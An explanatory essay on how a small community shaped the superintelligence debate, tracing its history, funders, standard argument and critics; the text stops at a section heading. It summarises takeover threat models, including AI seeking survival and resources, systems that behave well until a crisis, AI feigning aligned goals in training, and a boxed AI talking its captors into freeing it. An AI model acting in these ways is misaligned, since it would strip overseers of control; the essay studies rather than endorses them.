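# Who shapes the debate about superintelligence, and which outcomes it considers

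## What the critics claim and what would show it

Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. No such system exists, but several large companies are openly trying to build one, and heads of government have talked about the possibility in public since 2023. Most of the debate is about how dangerous such a system would be, but critics also object to how the debate has been framed. They say that a small community with shared assumptions set its terms, that this has narrowed the futures people consider, and that more disciplines and more of the public should take part.

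Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is a more distant milestone and would be far more capable. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets the threshold at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

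An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs because better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. In the strongest version of this loop, the growth rate itself rises with ability, and ability would in theory become infinite in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues expect that in any real system something would run short first and growth would flatten into an S-curve, though nobody knows at what point.

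An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The usual worry is that a superintelligence would pursue goals at odds with ours and that nobody could stop it.

In September 2023, O'Shaughnessy (2023) pointed out in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that chatbots made up basic facts and that more data and computing power were not guaranteed to bring further gains. By 2026, as Genewein and colleagues report, AI systems had constructed a proof that a version of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, drafting patches as they went. These results don't prove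 that superintelligence is coming, but critics of the debate can no longer base their case on the claim that the technology is a fantasy.

### Two questions with different answers

Framing is the choice of question, terms and comparisons, which makes some answers visible and leaves others out. Sensible answers to the question "how do we make superintelligence safe?" include better training methods, tests for deception and reliable ways of switching a system off. If the question is instead "should it be built, by whom and for what?", the possible answers include "no", "not yet", "only by a public body" and "build narrow tools for medicine instead". Someone who hears only the safety question never considers those answers, even to reject them.

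One of Müller and Spielkamp's main complaints in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaigning research group AlgorithmWatch, is that people have stopped asking what kinds of AI they want, and who should develop it under what constraints. They say the talk is now about aligning superintelligence with human values, "given that it is coming". (Alignment means getting an AI to act on the goals people want it to have.) Similarly, O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that calling alignment the central problem assumes both that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political.

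Müller and Spielkamp overreach in one place. They cite a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the best-known person predicting AI doom, as an example of gloomy belief in inevitability. But the article's headline calls for shutting AI development down, and people don't demand a shutdown of something they regard as inevitable. Whatever the other faults of his answer, Yudkowsky does address the question "should it be built?"

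Some critics who take very capable AI seriously also object to how the debate is framed. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises the habit of treating AGI as a single destination and measuring it against "human-level" ability. It proposes measuring how fast a system learns important new tasks, including tasks no human does. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want governments to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive.

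### Who is in the debate

People who talk about superintelligence hold different positions, but critics often write as if they were one group. O'Sullivan, for example, describes the loudest prophets as the people building the systems, and treats the safety researchers they employ as moral cover.

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues usefully sort experts by what they expect to happen, using the experts' own statements. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues are not neutral, since they work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI safety company. But their classification does not depend on their being right about the danger.

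Researchers who fear extinction, such as Yudkowsky and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, think that superintelligence is possible and may come soon, that automated research could speed its arrival, and that nobody is on track to learn how to control it. The leaders of the companies trying to build it accept much of this. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Amadori and colleagues, nearly every expert who thinks superintelligence is feasible soon also thinks that people would lose control of it if they built it before solving alignment. The company leaders are more hopeful that someone will solve alignment in time, so they keep building.

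People who want faster progress are harder to classify, because they want it for incompatible reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to take over many existing jobs while growth creates new ones, in an economy that still works much as it does now. He rejects the idea that AI might end up in charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts nearly everything the pessimists believe about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, and concludes that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence first.

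Some people hold several of these positions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10 to 25 percent. He has also argued for keeping democracies ahead of China, and has written an essay in which AI cures most diseases and leaves the political order roughly unchanged.

The differences matter most when critics argue from motive. Müller and Spielkamp reason that extinction is a convenient worry for a company because it doesn't threaten the business model: the profits are safe if AI stays under control, and they no longer matter if it doesn't. It is fair to suspect this motive in an executive who warns about AI while building it, but the suspicion is a poor argument against someone who asks the companies to stop. In 2023 Bengio and many others signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on AI experiments, which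 would have cost the companies a good deal had they complied. The companies did not comply, and Elon Musk, who also signed the letter, carried on founding AI ventures, which gives critics a reason to remain suspicious.

People who disagree in print may still know each other well. AI safety is the research community that grew up around concerns about loss of control and catastrophe. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes its researchers, funders and company staff as sharing cities, friends and sometimes homes. Any test of the critics' claims has to allow for both these ties and the real disagreements.

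### Concentration

The claim that a small community dominates the debate is the easiest of the three to check. The 2024 article *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* presents the scholarly version of this claim. It describes an epistemic community, meaning a network of people who share beliefs, methods and standards of evidence, and whose knowledge influences policy. It traces this community through its web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and follows its members into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

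Evidence for the critics' claim would be that a few funders pay for most of the work, that the same people appear as authors, advisers and expert witnesses, and that the papers mostly cite one another. Evidence against it would be that people with different training and separate funding reached the same views independently, or that policymakers hear mostly from people outside this group.

The answer also depends on which debate one measures. A group can dominate research on superintelligence simply because no one else works on it, and Transformer reports that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject. The same group might still have only a modest share of the conversation about AI in general. Critics who want to show that it dominates AI policy therefore need evidence from AI policy. According to O'Shaughnessy, once officials believe that superintelligence is urgent,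 they treat AI as a matter of national security, and decisions move to places like the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have no seat. If that is happening, meeting attendance lists and agendas should show it.

### Narrowing

Showing that concentration narrows the outcomes people consider is harder, because it requires explaining why something is missing. A researcher could collect the futures that appear in the community's scenarios, surveys and policy papers, then ask economists, historians, trade unionists or people in countries that host no AI company which futures they would consider, and see what the insiders left out. Even a clear gap would not be enough, since insiders writing about extinction may have left out other futures because they were off topic, not because they hadn't thought of them. Finding the supposedly missing futures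 in the insiders' work, or hearing the same futures from outsiders, would weaken the claim.

Müller and Spielkamp point to an essay on the intelligence explosion by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, both prominent in the community under criticism. It covers AI-enabled autocracy, new weapons, the governance of digital beings and a race for resources in space, but leaves out the environmental damage from running data centres. The omission could be read as a blind spot, although the essay does cover a fairly wide range of outcomes. Müller and Spielkamp also believe the community neglects a slower path to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against existential threats. They concede that it would take empirical research to establish how common such biases are.

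Concentration could be true and narrowing false. Small groups quarrel. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come and how risky it is. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction. Neither remark rests on a count. (Language models did most of the drafting of the report, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

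Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, and Yudkowsky are both leading figures in alignment. In the list of estimates that Amadori and colleagues take from Wikipedia, Christiano puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 50 percent and Yudkowsky puts it above 95. But they are disagreeing about the odds of one kind of outcome, while the critics' complaint is about which outcomes are considered at all. Disagreement over timelines and risk is therefore evidence against the view that the community thinks as one, but it leaves mostly open the claim that the range of outcomes has been narrowed.

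The debate could also narrow without being concentrated. A large field with hundreds of funders would miss the same futures if everyone in it had taken the same question from the newspapers.

### Remedy

The claim that wider engagement would correct the problem covers at least two different proposals. Some people want more kinds of expert, who might know things the forecasters don't. Sarma and colleagues would bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers on complex systems, and Genewein and colleagues, who work at one of the companies building the technology, call for a "massively interdisciplinary" effort. Others want to involve the public. O'Sullivan suggests giving citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses of AI. Members of these assemblies are chosen by lot to reflect a population, and they hear evidence, deliberate and make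 recommendations. Their role is mainly to say what people value and what they will put up with.

Either proposal would be supported by a case in which newcomers named an outcome or an option that insiders had missed, and somebody with power then acted on it. It would count against the claim if newcomers mostly repeated what the briefing experts told them, if they turned to other subjects without changing the debate about superintelligence, or if including more disciplines did not improve forecasts.

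O'Sullivan has an argument that none of those failures would refute. He notes that people can debate transport policy without understanding combustion engines, and he thinks they have a right to help decide what kinds of AI are built. If he is right, the public should have a say about superintelligence even if it never contributes a new idea. Because this is a claim about legitimacy, an experiment on the quality of deliberation can neither prove nor refute it.

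### What an idea's origins can show

Much of the criticism traces the history of the idea. O'Sullivan follows superintelligence from Cold War strategists through online forums to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good and was an early and large funder of AI safety. He concludes that talk of superintelligence is a cultural product.

No doubt it is, but concluding from this that superintelligence isn't coming would be the genetic fallacy, which treats the origin of a belief as settling whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, and benzene is in fact a ring. O'Sullivan mostly avoids the fallacy, and says outright that his proposals don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He gets closer to it when he describes universities that study AGI timelines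 as lending authority to "speculative fiction", because we can't tell whether a forecast is wrong from who paid for it and why.

A field's origins do help explain what its founders did not examine. If they thought of intelligence as a performance to be measured and ranked, they would naturally ask when machines will overtake us, and would be less likely to ask the questions that O'Sullivan's examples raise. Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, insists that data projects, including those involving AI, answer to the relationships and obligations of the people the data came from. Whether that approach has anything to offer on superintelligence is an open question, but the history helps explain why few people in the field have looked.

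Where experts got their views also affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If a hundred experts fear superintelligence because they all read the same book, their agreement should count for closer to one opinion than a hundred, though this doesn't make the book's argument any better or worse.

Defenders of the field can commit the fallacy as easily as its critics. The outlet Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety with roots in effective altruism. A reader could dismiss Transformer's article on insularity as an internal complaint, or trust it more because the outlet is criticising its own side. But readers can check directly whether AI safety researchers depend on the same few funders.

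## 1958 to 2020: how a small circle set the terms

### Before there was a movement

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers, died in 1957. His friend Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Histories of superintelligence often start with this sentence, but it doesn't mention intelligent machines, and Ulam doesn't say which of the two men had the idea. Von Neumann gave his own view of dangerous technology in *Can We Survive Technology*, a 1955 essay in Fortune. He blamed the danger on a world that had become too small and too badly organised for its inventions, a largely political diagnosis.

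The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones and set off what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought somebody would probably build it before 2000, and wrote that human survival depended on building it early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In an autobiographical note that the journalist James Barrat later found, Good wrote that "extinction" should replace "survival", because competition between countries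 would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: a computer that wakes up, a network that wakes up, people joined so closely to computers that together they count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Nine of the thirty entries in his list of sources are works of fiction, two of them his own.

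Vinge's paper covers a wider range of futures than much of what followed it. People might die out, or they might survive as something like livestock, with minds of roughly human ability doing menial work inside larger minds. Hardware might stop improving, which would leave a golden age with no further progress. People with amplified minds might form what he calls "a rather sinister elite". But Vinge gave politics almost no role. He argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because automation has such great advantages that a country that bans it merely lets someone else get there first.

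### Who took up the idea and who paid

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In the 1990s transhumanists argued on email lists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky all posted on the best known of these, the Extropians list. SJ Beard and Emile Torres's history of research on human extinction, which opens Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), says that scientists and novelists had worried about separate catastrophes for more than a century, and that transhumanists turned these worries into a single subject. Transhumanists feared that AI would go wrong, but they also wanted the future it might bring, so they looked for a safe way to build it. Bill Joy, a well-known computer scientist, proposed in *WIRED* in 2000 that people should instead stop developing technologies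 that are too dangerous, but the transhumanists mostly weren't interested.

That same year Yudkowsky, aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple with money from an internet business who paid for its early work. Its original plan was to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. Yudkowsky soon decided this would be fatal unless somebody first worked out how to make the machine friendly, and the institute changed course. In a later statement of its aims, the institute dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and said the real danger was indifference, because an AI might divert scarce resources that humans need to survive.

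In 2002 Bostrom published the paper that defined existential risk, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on a shared blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006, and Yudkowsky's contributions became the core of a new forum, LessWrong, in 2009. LessWrong's survey of its readers that year drew 166 replies, 160 of them from men, and its 2011 survey drew 1,090. Most of these readers were hobbyists. Far fewer people worked on the problem for a living, and they were often involved in each other's projects. Hanson was a research associate at Bostrom's institute, and Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of the book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited in 2008.

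The donors were few as well. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the Singularity Institute more than a million dollars over the years. DeepMind's founders approached Thiel at the institute's annual conference in 2010, and he became one of the company's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, who helped write Skype, founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* introduces the three as "a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer".

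Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a much larger audience. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) judged it by far the best work on a topic previously covered mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists. Brundage, who later worked at Bostrom's institute and then at OpenAI, also reports that Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, $1.5 million of which went towards a centre that Bostrom led. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found the year before, divided about $7 million, most of it Musk's, among 37 research teams.

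In December 2015 Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion, of which only a fraction arrived. Musk and Altman had recently warned the public that superintelligence might destroy humanity, and they were now trying to build it because they thought it would be safer in their hands. Donors from the effective altruism movement followed. Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start a centre for AI safety at Berkeley and pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Beard and Torres, in Beard and Hobson's anthology, think this money may have been the movement's most important contribution to the study of existential risk. They estimate that by 2020 a large share of the scholars in that field, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists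 with a longtermist outlook, meaning they made the far future a key moral priority.

The critics are right that a small community dominated this debate until about 2015, judging by who wrote about superintelligence, who funded the work and who attended the events.

### The standard argument

What this community handed on to the public was, above all, an argument. Bostrom hedges it heavily and spreads it over several chapters, but it comes down to four premises:

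1. Once AI can improve itself, it improves quickly.
2. One system gains a decisive lead over all others.
3. That system's goals need not be humane.
4. Superior intelligence is enough to take control.

In Bostrom's formula, as Brundage sets it out, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). At first human engineers supply the effort. After a crossover point the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system becomes more intelligent. If the difficulty then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate, and if the difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows down. The speed therefore depends on how hard the next improvement is, which nobody could measure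 in 2014. Bostrom said that he could not rule out a slow takeoff, but that people should take a moderate or fast one seriously.

Bostrom argues that a single project could get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the whole world. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, a project six months ahead will finish that climb before its rivals begin it.

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Brundage's example is a being as clever as Einstein whose only goal is to count blades of grass. This would be harmless on its own, but Bostrom adds that whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps that goal intact, gets smarter and acquires resources. A superintelligence would also do what people asked rather than what they meant. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's,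 suggested that an AI told to keep everyone safe and happy might bury them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

The last premise gets the least argument. In Yudkowsky's version, which Bostrom borrowed, the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom stated the premise only as an assumption, imagining programmers who choose the wrong goals by accident and build a superintelligence that wipes people out, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so".

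If all four premises are true, one system decides what happens to everyone, and the only open question is what goals it has. The result is catastrophe if its makers got the goals wrong, and life under an all-powerful, benevolent ruler if they got them right. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) traces this choice between "hostile" and "friendly" AI to a work that Yudkowsky published in 2001, and notes that most authors expected either the worst or the best outcome imaginable. Pueyo, an ecologist, also points out that if hostile AI results from badly specified goals, it is an engineering fault, and nobody has to ask about the economic system in which companies build the machine.

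### Sixteen combinations

Each of the four premises can be true or false, which gives sixteen combinations. The standard argument develops the one in which all four are true and includes little about the other fifteen.

The count is only an illustration, because premises can be partly true and these four are not independent. If AI improves slowly, for example, it is much harder for one system to get far ahead. A single combination can also contain several futures, and the count doesn't show how likely each combination is. Someone who is confident of all four premises has good reason to concentrate on the case where they all hold. Still, denying them one at a time is a quick way to see what the standard argument leaves out.

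**AI improves slowly.** One company or state still ends up far ahead, but it takes decades. In 2015, long before he joined those who fear extinction, Yoshua Bengio suggested that AI research might hit a wall because problems get exponentially more complex. He suggested that human intelligence may face the same wall, which could be why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their bigger brains. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster, which casts doubt on a formula in which effort drives growth. In this future the leading AI is more like a monopoly than a bomb. People see its power grow, and its faults show up while it is still weak enough to correct. They could get used to it and do nothing, or they could regulate it, sign a treaty about it or break up the company that owns it, so competition law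 would matter about as much as computer science.

**No system gets a decisive lead.** AI improves quickly, but it does so everywhere at once. Pueyo works out one version of this, in which engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment and firms compete in markets that governments barely regulate. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and push the others out. For all firms together, Pueyo writes the earnings they keep as

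RE = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

where F is the value of what they produce, w·L is the wage bill, i·K is what they pay to the owners of capital, δ·K is wear and tear on equipment and g is taxes minus subsidies. Competition pushes down every term that firms subtract. Wages fall to the minimum that keeps people alive and working, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Oddly, people might keep some jobs because their bodies are made of common materials, while computers need scarce ones. The owners do no better, since a firm that pays dividends loses to a firm that pays none, and software already does much of their work of allocating money. The economy may grow enormously without benefiting anyone.

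In this story, competition between firms drives the relentless growth, without any hostile machine or programming mistake. Pueyo relies heavily on the assumption that governments stand by, and it is hard to believe that the owners of capital would let their own income fall to zero without changing the rules. Pueyo hopes they would notice the threat and join everyone else in opposing it. But the story shows that a perfectly aligned AI could still leave most people badly off, a possibility missing from any argument that puts all the danger in the machine's goals.

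**The system's goals are humane.** In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace looks for gaps in the argument and asks what the world would be like if each gap mattered. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could produce a worthless future. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave the nose out. A system that learns values from many examples may learn them about as accurately. She accepts that this fails if a system only pretends to share our goals during training. If she is right, and one system still gains a decisive lead, people would get a decent ruler without extraordinary work on alignment. They would then argue about whose values it had learned and whether anybody could remove it from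 power.

**Intelligence is not enough for control.** In this future, a superintelligence has bad goals but can't do much to achieve them. It is a brilliant, untrustworthy adviser, and power belongs to whoever owns the factories and armies and whoever gets to consult it. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding says that people confuse two meanings of intelligence, cognitive ability and the general ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would go no faster and our power stations would produce no more energy. Many of our machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so even a genius could double their efficiency only once or twice. Vinge made a good counterargument in 1993. If captors who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in a house, over the years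 you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinding is right that thinking doesn't build power stations, but a system that can persuade people may be able to use the ones they have already built.

### Dissent within the circle

Several of these alternatives came from people at the centre of the community. Hanson debated Yudkowsky on their blog in 2008, and Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion. Hanson mainly argued that "intelligence" is just our name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental tools. He thought there was no single place to improve it, so he couldn't see how one project could race ahead of the rest of the world. He repeated this argument after reading Bostrom's book.

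In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described the future he expected instead. Engineers scan human brains and run them as software. These emulated minds, or "ems", can copy themselves, so billions soon compete for work, and wages fall to roughly what it costs to run an em. The economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living, and those with investments retire on them. No single ruler takes over, and the minds in charge want more or less what people want, because they are copies of people.

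Eric Drexler, known for a book on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019 while working at Bostrom's institute. He thought the field was wrong to picture superintelligence as one agent with long-term goals. Companies build AI systems to do particular jobs, such as translating a text or designing a chip, within limits on time and resources. Some of these systems help develop others, so AI can speed up AI research. Drexler argued that a collection of such services could eventually do everything a superintelligence could, without any one system improving itself or trying to run the world. People could still use the services to do harm.

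Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, gave a bleaker account in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In its first half, people use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure. Police departments reduce reported crime rather than actual crime, and investors get richer on paper while their real control over resources shrinks. Each system works as intended, but the measures drift away from what people care about, and people gradually lose their ability to steer society. In the second half, some systems learn to seek influence because doing so worked well in training. They behave well until a crisis causes many of them to fail at once, and by then people can't recover. Neither scenario involves a sudden intelligence explosion or a single leader, but people lose control in both.

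Bostrom considered more outcomes than his critics usually acknowledge. According to Brundage, he carefully summarises expert opinion as giving "a wide range of outcomes" a significant chance. One chapter of *Superintelligence* covers worlds with many competing AIs. His 2002 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four kinds, including futures where civilisation survives but gradually loses everything we value. He also warned of a "good-story bias", by which people dismiss boring scenarios as far-fetched because they make poor stories. A minority of effective altruists, mostly around the Foundational Research Institute, worried about futures with enough suffering to be worse than extinction.

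The community imagined more than two endings, but its debate was still narrow. The dissenters mostly argued about how superintelligence would arrive and in what form, while agreeing that it would arrive and transform everything. Hanson and Drexler had moved in the same transhumanist circles as Bostrom, and none of the three set out to ask whether people should build such systems. Hanson, an economist, wrote at length about wages and markets, but he presented the em economy largely as a forecast to which people should adapt.

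The debate with Hanson was public in 2008, but his book appeared two years after Bostrom's, and Drexler's and Christiano's accounts appeared five years after Bostrom's. By then Musk had given his $10 million, OpenAI existed, and the people with money had read the version with one machine and two possible outcomes. So the dissent inside the community is stronger evidence against the claim that its thinking was narrow than against the claim that the public got a narrow version of it.

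### The sceptics outside

Computer scientists joined the debate early. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, nearly all leading AI researchers and none from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. They talked for several months and met in California in February 2009.

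Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They also made an early complaint that the debate was too narrow, saying that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the broad spectrum of opportunities and problems in between. The panel's own list, which now looks rather good, included criminals who use AI to write better malware, machines that seem to care about people, and the question of who pays when an autonomous system does harm.

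The panel wanted to tell the public why scientists were comfortable, but its interim report gives no argument for the panel's scepticism beyond remarking that progress had been slow. The report did recommend more research on how to define an intelligence explosion and how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, which was more than most of the field was doing. The panel consisted almost entirely of computer scientists, so it was about as narrow as the circle it criticised, but it did notice the problem and suggested bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

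Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs a bookmarking website, attacked the argument from another direction in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He laid out the premises fairly and admitted that each sounds reasonable, then made fun of the conclusion. He joked that Stephen Hawking, one of the cleverest people alive, could do little if his cat didn't want to get into its carrier. He was challenging the fourth premise, and his point was roughly the same as Vinding's.

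Cegłowski also defended what he called the outside view. If strangers in robes offer a clever proof that you should join their commune, you can decline without finding the flaw in it. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to spend time on, but it can't show that an argument is wrong, and a person who applied it in 2016 would have dismissed a good deal of what AI has since done. Cegłowski also said that belief in superintelligence flatters programmers by making them the most important people in history, and distracts them from the harm they already do by collecting everyone's data. His criticism holds up better as a remark about which questions programmers enjoyed and which they avoided.

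### Was everyone else ignoring the question?

Defenders of the community say it was small because nobody else would do the work. Anyone could join the mailing lists or post on LessWrong, but most scholars thought the subject was silly.

The record mostly supports them on AI researchers. Bostrom liked to point out that scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the AAAI panel, Selman recalls that warnings about the risk came from outside AI and that researchers found them too alarmist. Researchers did think human-level AI was possible. In a survey of experts that Bostrom helped run in 2012 and 2013, the median answer, as Pueyo reports it, was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040. But the profession left it to a few philosophers and hobbyists to ask what would happen after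 that.

Superintelligence did receive some attention. In October 1964, Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (1964), a feature in *Fortune*, connected artificial intelligence with the ancient fear that our creations will destroy us, so readers of a business magazine knew about the worry before Good's paper came out. The AAAI panel briefly considered the intelligence explosion and put it aside. IJCAI (2009), one of the main conferences in AI, gave the panel's findings an hour on a Wednesday afternoon.

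Researchers who changed their minds did so mainly because the technology had improved. Selman's main explanation is that, after more than fifty years, machines were starting to see and hear. Money also helped, and Selman was among the researchers who received grants from Musk's gift. Most of the 37 grants funded technical work on making AI safe, though a few funded research on law, economics and autonomous weapons. From about 2015, more people were working on the question that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had posed, and many of the newcomers were computer scientists with no history in transhumanism.

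The reply is weaker for other disciplines, some of which had worked on related questions for years without calling it research on superintelligence. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote a long study of machine intelligence and the future of technology, *Summa Technologiae*, in 1964. According to nworbmot's *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, it drew little notice, and no full English translation appeared until 2014, the year of Bostrom's book. Members of a mailing list could not be expected to read it in Polish, but the scholars Brundage mentions were much easier to find. They studied how societies can steer new technologies and build values into their design, and they wrote in English. Brundage, who belonged to that field, thought Bostrom's chapters on society were clear but abstract. For instance, Bostrom proposed that people should slow down dangerous technologies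 and speed up protective ones, but gave little idea of which ones or how. Scholars who had spent their careers on that problem could have explained to him why it was difficult.

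## 2021 to 2024: the critique of the field's values and methods

Before 2020, most debate about superintelligence was over whether and how it would arrive. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp asked whose idea of a good future the field was trying to protect. Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so they were criticising ideas that their own workplaces had helped to spread.

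In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) wrote about the study of existential risk as a whole, which covers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. They mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", the oldest and most influential way of thinking in the field. A revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024), appeared in Beard and Hobson's anthology.

### The techno-utopian approach

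Cremer and Kemp trace the approach to three beliefs. Transhumanists hope for posthuman beings, such as modified humans or digital minds, whose lives would be longer and better than ours. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when they live, so they consider a world with more happy people better. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever we expect to be best for the far future.

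Together these beliefs make the future far more important than the present. Bostrom estimated that a civilisation that spread through space and turned matter into computers could run 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. Not every author accepts all three beliefs, and Cremer and Kemp treat the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model like "capitalism". They find much of it in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

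Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk shows what the approach implies. It covers anything that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or permanently destroy "its potential for desirable future development". Fulfilling that potential requires "technological maturity", roughly the most productive economy and the greatest control over nature that are possible. By this definition, a civilisation that levels off before reaching that point has suffered an existential catastrophe.

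If people lived for another billion years in fair and sustainable societies, but without major technical progress, this would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone next year. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find this strange. Bostrom doesn't have to consider the two equally bad, but a total utilitarian who accepts his numbers will consider them almost equally bad. Ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, come to 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years, which is one part in 10⁴¹ of Bostrom's larger figure.

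Ord tried to keep such judgements out of his definition. He calls a risk existential if it threatens humanity's long-term potential, and he leaves it to a future "Long Reflection" to decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. They accept that almost everyone would want to avoid nuclear winter or an asteroid strike, but expect much less agreement beyond such cases. They credit Bostrom for stating his values openly, because readers can then reject them.

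### How rare are these values?

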